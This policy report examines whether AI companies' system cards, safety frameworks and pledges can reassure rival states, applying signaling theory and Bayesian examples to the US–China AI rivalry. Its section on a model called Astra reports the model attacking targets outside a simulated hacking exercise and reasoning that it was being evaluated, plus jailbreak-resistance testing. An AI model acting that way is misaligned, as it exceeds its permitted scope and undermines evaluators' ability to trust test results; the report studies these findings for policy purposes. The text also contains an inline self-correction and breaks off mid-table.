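# Private-sector transparency as a channel for reassurance between states on AI

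## What states want to know about each other's AI, and what companies publish

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish test results, safety policies and promises about their own conduct. They write mostly for customers, regulators and the public at home, but officials in rival capitals can read the same documents and draw conclusions about the companies' home countries. Some specialists in arms control and AI policy hope that such private-sector transparency can make states less afraid of each other's AI, as agreements between governments have sometimes reduced fear of armies and missiles.

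### Confidence-building measures and reassurance

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of misreading each other, such as a notification, an exchange of information or a hotline. In Cold War Europe, governments feared that a large exercise could be cover for a surprise attack. So in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), 35 states promised to notify one another at least 42 days before any exercise with 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. The two sides first observed each other's exercises under these rules in 1987. According to the OSCE, the security organization that grew out of the CSCE, the observers could confirm compliance, and the contacts between officers helped build trust.

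The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, keeps a long list of confidence-building measures (CBMs), from exchanging calendars of military exercises to covering artillery barrels. Under its principles, CBMs are voluntary and a state may adopt one alone. The two sides do not need equal forces or a shared view of the danger, but both must want to avoid escalation. UNODA also finds no correlation between the number of measures a state takes part in and how secure or stable it is, so the number of published documents may be a poor measure of progress.

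Reassurance means convincing another state that one's intentions or activities are less threatening than it fears. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly 2025) summarizes the message as "I mean you no harm." Reassurance is difficult because a state that arms for its own defense looks to other states much like one preparing to attack, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. A state can faithfully carry out a confidence-building measure (CBM) and still fail to reassure, because reassurance requires a change in what the other side believes.

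Scholars have long disputed whether rival states can reassure each other, and Yoder and Haynes (2020) call the dispute one of the most intractable in the study of international relations. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, so even two harmless states end up as competitors. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that trustworthy states can sometimes prove themselves through costly signals, acts that a state with bad intentions would have to sacrifice too much to imitate. A Toda Peace Institute report on US–China relations lists among the assumptions behind reassurance that wars often result from miscalculation. Better information helps where miscalculation is the danger, but it will not reassure a government that correctly believes its rival is building AI to defeat it.

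### What a government wants to know

Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss this in public. Ahead of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees the resulting plans for a dialogue and an incident channel as confidence-building rather than arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification and leave both sides free to develop what they like. In November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

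Most basically, a government wants to know how capable its rival's AI is. Without that knowledge, it could mistake rapid AI progress for a sign of imminent aggression. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a stage of US–China information exchange to keep either side from making this mistake. But capability is hard to assess. Observers can count tanks, but they have to test an AI model to measure its capability, and testing is always incomplete. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that human testers cannot spend enough time questioning a large model to uncover everything it can do.

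A government also wants to know whether a rival's developers have their systems under control. The two sides' interests overlap more here, because a serious loss of control in one country could harm the other. Researchers at Anthropic, a leading US developer, warned that increasingly powerful models could escape human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the warnings drew attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. A foreign official could reasonably find such a warning reassuring, as evidence that the company is looking for the problem, or worrying, as evidence that the problem is real and American developers have not solved it.

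Military use is harder to see from outside. A single general-purpose model can summarize intelligence, select targets or automate cyberattacks, and Shoker et al. stress that having the technology does not predict how a state intends to use it. A government that studies only its rival's own models can also miss the rival's military use of foreign ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista 2026) reported in July that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defense.

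States also want to know about accidents involving each other's AI, and whether anyone would report them. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relays a CNN account of a near miss in the spring of 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the resulting report described it as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were in the air and personnel were preparing to board when a closer review exposed the mistake. The public learned of it from journalists months later, in September. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, so it remained unclear which company, if any, should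 explain the error.

### Why so much of the knowledge sits in companies

An army that gives notice of an exercise knows how many tanks it is sending because it owns them. Governments rarely have that kind of direct knowledge of advanced AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability, design the systems, run most of the tests and see the failures first. Each has a home state, the state whose law and government have primary power over the company. The United States is the home state of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its power over them does not give it the knowledge their engineers have.

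The US government's dealings with Anthropic in the summer of 2026 show how dependent a home state can become on an AI company. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a newspaper article, reports that the Air Force ordered many of the country's biggest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month, the contractors heard that they could ignore the order for now. Meanwhile, senior officials at the National Security Agency argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model.

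The companies know most about capability and control, but they do not know everything a rival would like to learn. The same newspaper report mentions tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, and the results of those tests and the plans that depend on them belong to the government. Their knowledge of accidents depends on who was using the model. A developer that sees its system misbehave in the laboratory can report it, but the developer of the chatbot in the ship case may not have known that an analyst was feeding it intercepts.

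### What companies publish

Three kinds of document matter most for a foreign reader.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks from its AI models, including models that may not exist yet. In it, the company names the dangers it tests for, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The company also defines which test results would count as dangerous and commits to a response, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

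In the system card that accompanies a model, the company describes the model's abilities, test results, known failures and safeguards. Someone who wants to know what a developer has built, rather than what it plans to do about future dangers, will start with this document.

A company pledge is a public promise about conduct, often made jointly and at a government's invitation. In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, AI companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of whether companies kept these promises, splits that sentence into separate indicators for sharing with other companies and sharing with government. These needed separating because the wording is vague. "Work toward" commits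 a company to very little, and "governments" could mean only the home state or other states as well.

### The 2023 workshop

An early workshop organized by OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California discussed in detail how a system card might serve as a confidence-building measure between states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), published that August, presents the proceedings. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The 23 named authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as researchers from think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security. They wrote in a personal capacity, and some other participants chose to stay anonymous. The author list includes no Chinese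 organizations, which is a gap in a discussion of how to build confidence between rivals.

The participants named six groups of measures and were frank about the weaknesses of each.

| Measure | What it would involve | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Direct lines for clarifying who, or what, caused an escalation | China's military refused a US call after the February 2023 balloon crisis |
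| Incident sharing | A common record of security incidents involving AI | No agreed definition of an "incident," and unclear incentives to report one |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Documents on intended uses, limitations and test results | Outsiders struggle to verify the contents |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Marks that reveal AI-made text, images or audio and trace their source | Attackers can remove or forge the marks |
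| Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises | Joint attempts to provoke dangerous behavior from a model, and rehearsals of a crisis | Hard to organize where trust is low |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Common material for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests | Arms-export rules cover some of the material, and refusals address only known dangers |

The main reason for bringing in non-state developers was that most developers of the relevant models are not governments, so a measure that involves only governments leaves them out. The proceedings add a second reason, which seems at least as important.

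*(Correction to the sentence above, which came out garbled: it should read "The proceedings add a second reason, which matters at least as much.")*

Policymakers may struggle to reassure other states if they do not know what AI capabilities exist in their own country. A diplomat needs information from the developer before telling another state that a model is harmless or dangerous.

System cards appealed to the participants because a company can publish one without giving anyone access to the model or revealing how to copy it. Shoker and colleagues argue more generally in the proceedings that safety research is separate from performance research, so rivals can cooperate on safety while protecting their technical lead. The two are not entirely separate, because a test result showing that a model can find flaws in software is safety information that also shows how powerful the model is.

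Shoker and colleagues (2024) describe how a card might help in a crisis. Suppose a developer has disclosed that its model invents details when it merges documents, and a military using that model later acts on a false report. The military's claim that the system malfunctioned is then easier to believe, because the developer had disclosed the weakness before the incident. This works only if the other side knows which model was involved and trusts that the card was honest.

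The proceedings give little assurance that system cards are honest. Cards often described a base model, the version that exists before the developer refines it for public use, and outsiders could rarely obtain that version to repeat the tests. Participants noted that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their base models can do. The participants therefore wanted joint red teaming to back up the cards, which again involves rival governments that have little trust in each other. The workshop produced proposals but did not test whether any foreign government would find a system card reassuring.

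The remaining questions are whether company disclosure can replace measures that states would otherwise have to agree on, and whether governments give it less weight because the company may be biased, controlled by its home state or unable to bind that state.

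## How a company document becomes evidence for a foreign government

A system card or a pledge is useful evidence to a foreign government only if a company with worse intentions, or a more dangerous model, would have been less likely to publish it. Political scientists developed this test for messages between states, decades before anyone applied it to AI companies. It works fairly well for company documents, but a large complication is that the foreign government mostly wants to know about the company's home state, not the company itself.

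### Cheap talk and costly signals

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew the basic distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or gesture that a deceiver can produce as easily as an honest actor. An index is behavior that would take too great a sacrifice to fake, or that is too much a part of the actor to be faked. Scholars now speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead, as Snyder notes in *Robert Jervis* (2000). Cheap talk is as easy to produce when it is false as when it is true. The newer terms are confusing because a costly signal is roughly what Jervis called an index.

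A company's assurance that it takes security seriously is weak evidence, because a careless company could say the same. A public demonstration in which its model solves a hard problem is closer to an index, meaning evidence that is hard to fake, because a weak model could not have produced the answer. But such demonstrations only prove strength, which limits their value for reassurance. A company has no equally good way to show what it cannot do, because it could make a strong model look weak or keep it hidden.

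Cheap talk can still carry information. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites a result by the economists Crawford and Sobel that communication can be more precise when the interests of sender and receiver are more closely aligned. By that reasoning, a rival government might take seriously a plain warning about a danger both countries share, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but probably not a plain statement that a model has no military use.

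When interests conflict, a signal is credible only if it exposes the sender to some loss. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to do this. They can tie their hands by committing themselves in public, because a domestic audience will punish them if they back down. They can also sink costs by spending money at the outset, for instance on mobilizing troops, that they can't recover whatever happens next. Fearon was mainly concerned with threats, and a leader who means a threat can lose almost nothing by making it, since the punishment comes only from backing down. Signals of good intentions usually require even an honest sender to give something up.

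Kydd found that such signals can succeed between states that mistrust each other only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. For example, a state that wants only security runs a risk by cutting its arms first, but it gains a great deal if the other side follows. A state that wants conquest would be giving up the means to achieve it. There may therefore be a cut small enough for the first state to risk but too large for the second to make as a bluff, and a rival that sees such a cut learns that the state making it wants only security. Kydd used this model to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's reassurance of the West at the end of the Cold War. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects the model predicts, but the direction alone is not enough to work out how large a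 gesture a government needs to make.

### Four kinds of cost

Tying hands and sinking costs differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its size depends on what the sender later does. These two differences allow four combinations. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identified the other two and named them installment costs and reducible costs. In October 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner 2023), which applied all four mechanisms to AI. The table puts Quek's examples from relations between states, with an ordinary public threat as the example of tying hands, beside the CSET report's examples for companies.

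| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example between states | Example for an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only for breaking its word | A public threat that a leader cannot drop without embarrassment | Publishing facts about a model's training data, performance and dangerous capabilities |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Investing in facilities for testing models |
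| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining and guarding the base | Committing to monitor AI incidents in real time |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a chance to earn the money back | Building bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly | Publishing impact assessments and the results of internal audits |

Some of the company examples fit their categories better than others. Publishing information about a model ties a company's hands only if someone can later find out that it was false. An audit is a reducible cost only if the company can make up for the expense and embarrassment by behaving well afterward, presumably by earning its customers' trust. The definition in the report's summary is also narrower than its list. CSET describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands but not sunk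 costs, which are lost either way and work by showing how much the sender was prepared to lose.

In December 2017, Quek tested how costly a signal must be for people to believe it, in an experiment with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly." They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a signal with a cost of 2 was no more credible than one with a cost of 0, and credibility jumped only at 10. Reducible costs raised credibility even at 2.

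If AI disclosure works the same way, a long system card that takes a few weeks of staff time to write may be no more persuasive abroad than a press release. A deposit that the company forfeits if an auditor finds the card false might be more persuasive for less money. But Quek tested how members of the public respond to threats between unnamed countries, whereas a foreign ministry would be weighing a reassurance from a known rival. An earlier game experiment by Quek is also discouraging. Players with strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents gave way equally often with or without the signal.

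Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask which of the four costs could reassure states that fear American AI. Their hardest case is a United States on its way to a "decisive strategic advantage," a lead so great that it could indefinitely get what it wants from every other country. Sunk costs and installment costs fail here because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it can overrun them, so it will accept any such cost that a restrained state would. Tied hands fail if the advantage is worth more than the lost reputation. They have most hope for reducible costs, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and forfeit if it broke its promise.

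Patell and Guest add two difficulties that also apply to companies. Under the power-shift problem, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to an actor that AI has made far richer and stronger. Under the type-shift problem, the people who made a promise may leave or change their minds. Still, they think the realistic case is easier than the hardest one. Rivals do not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it or what it would do with it. A signal then only has to keep a worried government below the threshold for striking first, and a small change of belief might be enough.

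### The GPT-4 system card and the delayed Claude

*Decoding Intentions* tested its ideas on two decisions by American companies. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023 with a detailed system card. Imbrie and colleagues judged that the card was well received by researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks, but was less effective as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They attributed this to the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had released the chatbot as a low-key "research preview," using an older model that other customers already had, and without publishing comparable safety tests. Its success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to move products through internal review faster. OpenAI had not meant the launch as a statement about safety, but observers learned more about the company's priorities from it than from the card.

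Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and colleagues classified the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and concluded that the delay made its safety commitments more credible.

That is a reasonable reading, though the signal was weaker than the label suggests. Quek distinguishes installments that a sender cannot escape from those it can stop paying, and a company can end a delay whenever it chooses. Outsiders also have trouble telling restraint from an unfinished product. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, includes the complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models that the company presented as frontier models. Anthropic also amended its core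 safety principle as competition grew, and AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as saying that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety." The original delay may have been entirely sincere, but sincerity in one year is limited evidence about conduct three years later, which is Patell and Guest's type-shift problem.

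The comparison caused trouble inside OpenAI because Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, sat on its board. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023) reproduces a New York Times account of an email in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, told colleagues he had reprimanded Toner. Altman considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic study of how the public can read the intentions of countries and companies. Senior leaders then discussed whether to remove her. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report that Altman had played board members against one another to get her removed.

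The board fired Altman that November, and he returned within days. Some commentators attributed the firing to the paper. But according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for The Verge, Toner testified in 2026 that the reason was a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, rather than any single event.

### Several audiences for one document

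Toner and her co-authors had written for policymakers, and Altman read the report with a regulator in mind. Company documents are also routinely read by people they were not written for. Customers read a system card to judge the model's quality, while regulators look for evidence of diligence, investors for a lead over competitors, and competitors for hints about method. A foreign intelligence analyst may be the last reader the company considered. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal gets its meaning from how a community uses it, and a foreign defense ministry does not share the habits of the company's intended readers.

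For example, University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The model was so good at finding ways into computer systems that Anthropic gave it only to selected technology partners, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. A regulator could correctly conclude from this that Anthropic had shown restraint, an investor that it had built something its competitors had not, and a government outside the circle of partners that an American company now held a tool for breaking into its networks.

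Making the signal more costly does not make it more reassuring. Anthropic made its claim about the danger more believable by giving up sales, but that danger was what alarmed the excluded government. Gentler wording might have calmed foreign readers, but it would have misled domestic ones.

An extra audience can also make a document more trustworthy. A company that lies in a system card risks losing customers, and it may face fines where the law penalizes false disclosure. A foreign government that cannot punish the company itself benefits because customers and regulators can. This makes the document more believable on points that they check, such as whether the model works as advertised, than on points that interest only a foreign military.

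### From the company to its state

A company document can reassure a foreign government only if it meets two conditions. The company's account must be accurate and complete, and the company's caution must be evidence of how its home state will behave. CSET warns that companies' motives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered, and that this may make signals less effective.

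A government's domestic acts can be evidence of its foreign policy because the same leaders control both. When Gorbachev's government, which also commanded the Soviet army, released dissidents and loosened limits on emigration, Western governments came to trust Soviet intentions more. A company's decision to delay a chatbot is weaker evidence of a state's intentions because the people who make it do not command military forces.

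A company document is also stronger evidence about the company's home state when it reports a worrying capability than when it reports restraint. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman system for the board game Go. The military researchers consistently connected the company's capabilities with American state power. That connection had some basis, since a state can buy what its companies build. But buying a system does not commit the state to the company's restraint. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, yet US security officials still wanted it for the Pentagon's systems.

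Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much each link matters. The figures here are invented. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's AI effort is restrained. A leading company in the rival state then makes a safety pledge. A company would do this with probability 0.9 if the effort were restrained and, because a pledge requires little of the company, with probability 0.8 if it were not. Multiplying each starting belief by the matching probability gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for restraint and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for no restraint. Restraint's share of the total is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%, so the pledge has raised the government's estimate by about three percentage points.

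| What the foreign government learns | Probability if the state is restrained | Probability if it is unrestrained | New belief that the state is restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes a pledge | 0.90 | 0.80 | 33% |
| The company performs a costly act | 0.50 | 0.10 | 68% |
| It performs the costly act, but reflects its state only 40% of the time | 0.38 | 0.22 | 43% |
| It reports the costly act, reflects its state only 40% of the time and may be lying | 0.50 | 0.38 | 36% |

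The costly act is much stronger evidence of restraint than the pledge, even though restrained senders perform it less often. This is because they are five times as likely as unrestrained senders to perform the act, but barely more likely to make the pledge.

That result assumes that the company is a perfect stand-in for its state. Suppose the company reflects the state only 40% of the time and otherwise follows its own business reasons, performing the act with probability 0.3 whether or not the state is restrained. The probability of the act is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 if the state is restrained and 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22 if it is not. Belief in restraint now rises to only 43%. The act has lost most of its value as evidence about the state, although the company gave up just as much to perform it.

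In the bottom row, the government also doubts whether the company is telling the truth, because it has only the company's word that it acted. One in five companies that did nothing would claim to have acted, which leaves belief at 36%, not much higher than with the pledge.

Ten independent pledges of the kind in the top row would raise belief to about 58% if companies were perfect stand-ins for their state, but companies that sign the same text at the same summit are not giving independent evidence, so their pledges would raise it by less. The home state could do more by tying its own conduct more closely to the company's. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* includes the lesson that public and private messages can be powerful when they are coupled. If official conduct persuaded the foreign government that the company reflects its state 80% of the time, the costly act would raise belief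 to about 58% instead of 43%.

### Whether costs look the same from abroad

The probabilities in such a calculation are the foreign reader's guesses, and readers in different countries may guess differently. CSET concedes that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, or from firms in other countries. An American analyst sees a delayed release as lost revenue. An official from a country where the state directs its leading companies might suspect that the government ordered the delay and will compensate the company, in which case the company has lost nothing. American officials could suspect the same when a Chinese developer such as Z.ai delays a release.

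Signaling theory seems especially open to this objection because audience costs sound specific to leaders who face voters, but the evidence is less clear-cut. Quek cites several recent studies that find audience costs in authoritarian states too. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader who broke a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. A Chinese reader could reasonably discount American promises on that ground. The objection therefore does not show that costly signals fail across political systems, but it does mean that an act reassures only if the reader abroad can see what the sender lost and believes that the loss was real.

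### Brundage's case for credible signals

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks the problem is hard but solvable, and that too few people are working on it. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, a post from before the 2024 US election, he calls an AI system or organization benign if it is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be highly confident that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable one, or let thieves cause one with its technology. They should be able to trust what it says about risks, safeguards and how customers use its systems. They also need to know that it has no plans to harm others, and that they would see any change of plan early enough to respond. Accurate system cards would help most with the statements about risks and use. Early warning of changed plans addresses the type-shift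 problem, but a document about a finished model cannot provide that warning.

Brundage argues that the problem is urgent because developers and militaries that cannot tell whether their rivals are being careful will cut corners to avoid falling behind. If they could tell, they would have more room to be careful themselves. Checking is difficult because the same AI system can serve harmless and harmful ends, and the evidence needed may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Volkswagen was able to cheat on emissions even though cars are a much narrower technology. But Brundage also points out that nuclear powers learned to let adversaries inspect their weapons facilities, and that inspectors regularly visit chemical factories without giving away the owners' secrets.

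Several of Brundage's proposals would give a foreign government more reason to believe that a company's document is truthful. Neutral auditors could confirm a company's claims without publishing the evidence. Rivals could exchange information in small steps, each waiting for the other to reciprocate before sharing more. Whistleblowers anywhere in the world could earn rewards for exposing deception, such as a laboratory showing its auditors a specially chosen model. Brundage also wants governments to keep track of the computing power needed for large AI projects, because a state or company that might be running a secret project will remain under suspicion however benign its known projects are. A system card cannot rule out a secret project, because it describes only the model its publisher chose to describe.

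Brundage would begin with high-profile trials on commercial systems and leave military ones until later. The trials would follow the example of the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. Brundage acknowledges that no company's pre-release testing had come close to the standard the post sets. A military that could prove its AI benign might also choose not to, because it wants its rivals to fear it or because the proof would require it to give up options it wants to keep.

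## What safety frameworks and system cards reveal and leave out

Many leading developers have promised to publish information about severe risks from their models. On May 21, 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, France's Mistral and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

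### The text of the Seoul commitments

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, commits each company to defining the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company also commits to explaining how it chose that threshold, giving examples and monitoring how close its models come to it. The company sets the threshold itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate," so two signatories can comply with very different limits. A foreign reader therefore can't assume that "below the threshold" means the same thing at both companies.

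The strongest promise in the text is that a company will, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold. But the company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Signatories may also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, so a company could loosen a threshold shortly before a model reached it and still argue that it had complied.

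Companies may withhold details from publication that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments. This rule is sensible for public safety, but it complicates reassurance between states. An official in Beijing who reads an American framework knows that Washington may have a fuller version, and can guess that the missing parts concern the most dangerous capabilities.

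The Seoul commitments cover only general-purpose frontier models, so they exclude a targeting system built for a single military task. They also create no body to hear complaints, so enforcement depends on others choosing to object. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its commitments. According to Time magazine, they objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published no detailed account of its safety tests for over a month. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute had checked the model.

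The commitments do not settle that dispute. Signatories promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, but they set no deadline. The commitments also do not define when a model counts as deployed, and Google had labeled the March version experimental. If British legislators could get only a statement from a company with a large laboratory in Britain, a rival government should not expect more.

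### One framework, from threshold to release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good example of how a framework works, because the company published something at nearly every stage. Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a given danger, its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize severe risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

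According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results.

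Some of the evidence came from benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. On one task, for instance, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that. So OpenAI built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on that set, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

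The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack widely used software. The experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas for the attack. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

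Whether this amounts to "many" hardened systems is a matter of judgment. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it solve 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result as a reason to avoid the Critical label. It applied the label anyway, and deserves some credit from foreign readers for doing so.

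OpenAI then put safeguards in place. Inside the company, it encrypted copies of the model, monitored all work in which Astra used tools and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. For outside users, it trained Astra to refuse more requests, added systems to detect misuse and restricted the most advanced hacking functions to approved testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

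OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, then recommended release, and senior leadership made the decision. The company released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. Crossing the highest threshold led to delays and more safeguards but did not prevent release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk." In April 2025, the company said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI did not rely on that exception for Astra because it judged its safeguards sufficient, but a foreign government should know that the exception appeared in the policy.

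### Reading the Astra card from abroad

An analyst in a rival capital without special access can check some of the claims in the Astra system card and the company's accompanying posts, but has no way to check many of the most important ones.

| Subject | What OpenAI published | What the foreign analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Benchmark scores and accounts of successful attacks | Try the public benchmarks on the public version, and watch for software patches |
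| Refusals | Scores on forbidden requests | Send similar requests to the public version |
| Internal use | Rules for staff use, and rates of misbehavior in replayed staff tasks | Take them on trust |
| Versions with fewer restrictions | Their existence, and some test results | Guess who has them |
| Security of the weights | The kinds of protection in use | Take them on trust, or try to steal the weights |
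| Unreleased models | News that a large training run had resumed on August 28 | Infer that a successor is coming, but not how capable it is |

Even the benchmark scores are harder to check than they look. OpenAI's published hacking results reflect Daybreak Blue, an access program for vetted defenders. OpenAI asked Astra to write demonstration attacks for known kinds of flaws, which defenders use to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI is restricting access in "high-risk jurisdictions," so an analyst in such a country could test the public version thoroughly and learn little about what approved American users can do.

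OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual refusals, to measure dangerous biological abilities. This is good testing practice because refusals can hide what a model can do. A foreign government also learns from it that a less restricted model exists, but can't infer from the testing alone whether any military or intelligence agency has a similar version.

Some of what OpenAI withholds would help attackers, such as the names of the vulnerable products and the details of the attacks. The public account of safeguards summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's leaders used in full when they approved the launch. A foreign analyst judging that decision therefore has less evidence than the people who made it. OpenAI also describes the test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do and acknowledges that better prompting or further training could reveal more.

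Outside testers provide a partial remedy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. A rival government can give these figures more weight than OpenAI's own claim that Astra is better aligned, although they still appear in a document that OpenAI controls. The testers also had little time. Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI models, had three days and often saw Astra reason that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

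### The AI Safety Index

A ministry without the staff to read every framework and card could start with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven independent reviewers graded the evidence, which the institute had collected up to June 3 from public documents and a survey of the companies. The reviewers included Robert Trager, a scholar of diplomatic communication, and Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

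| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
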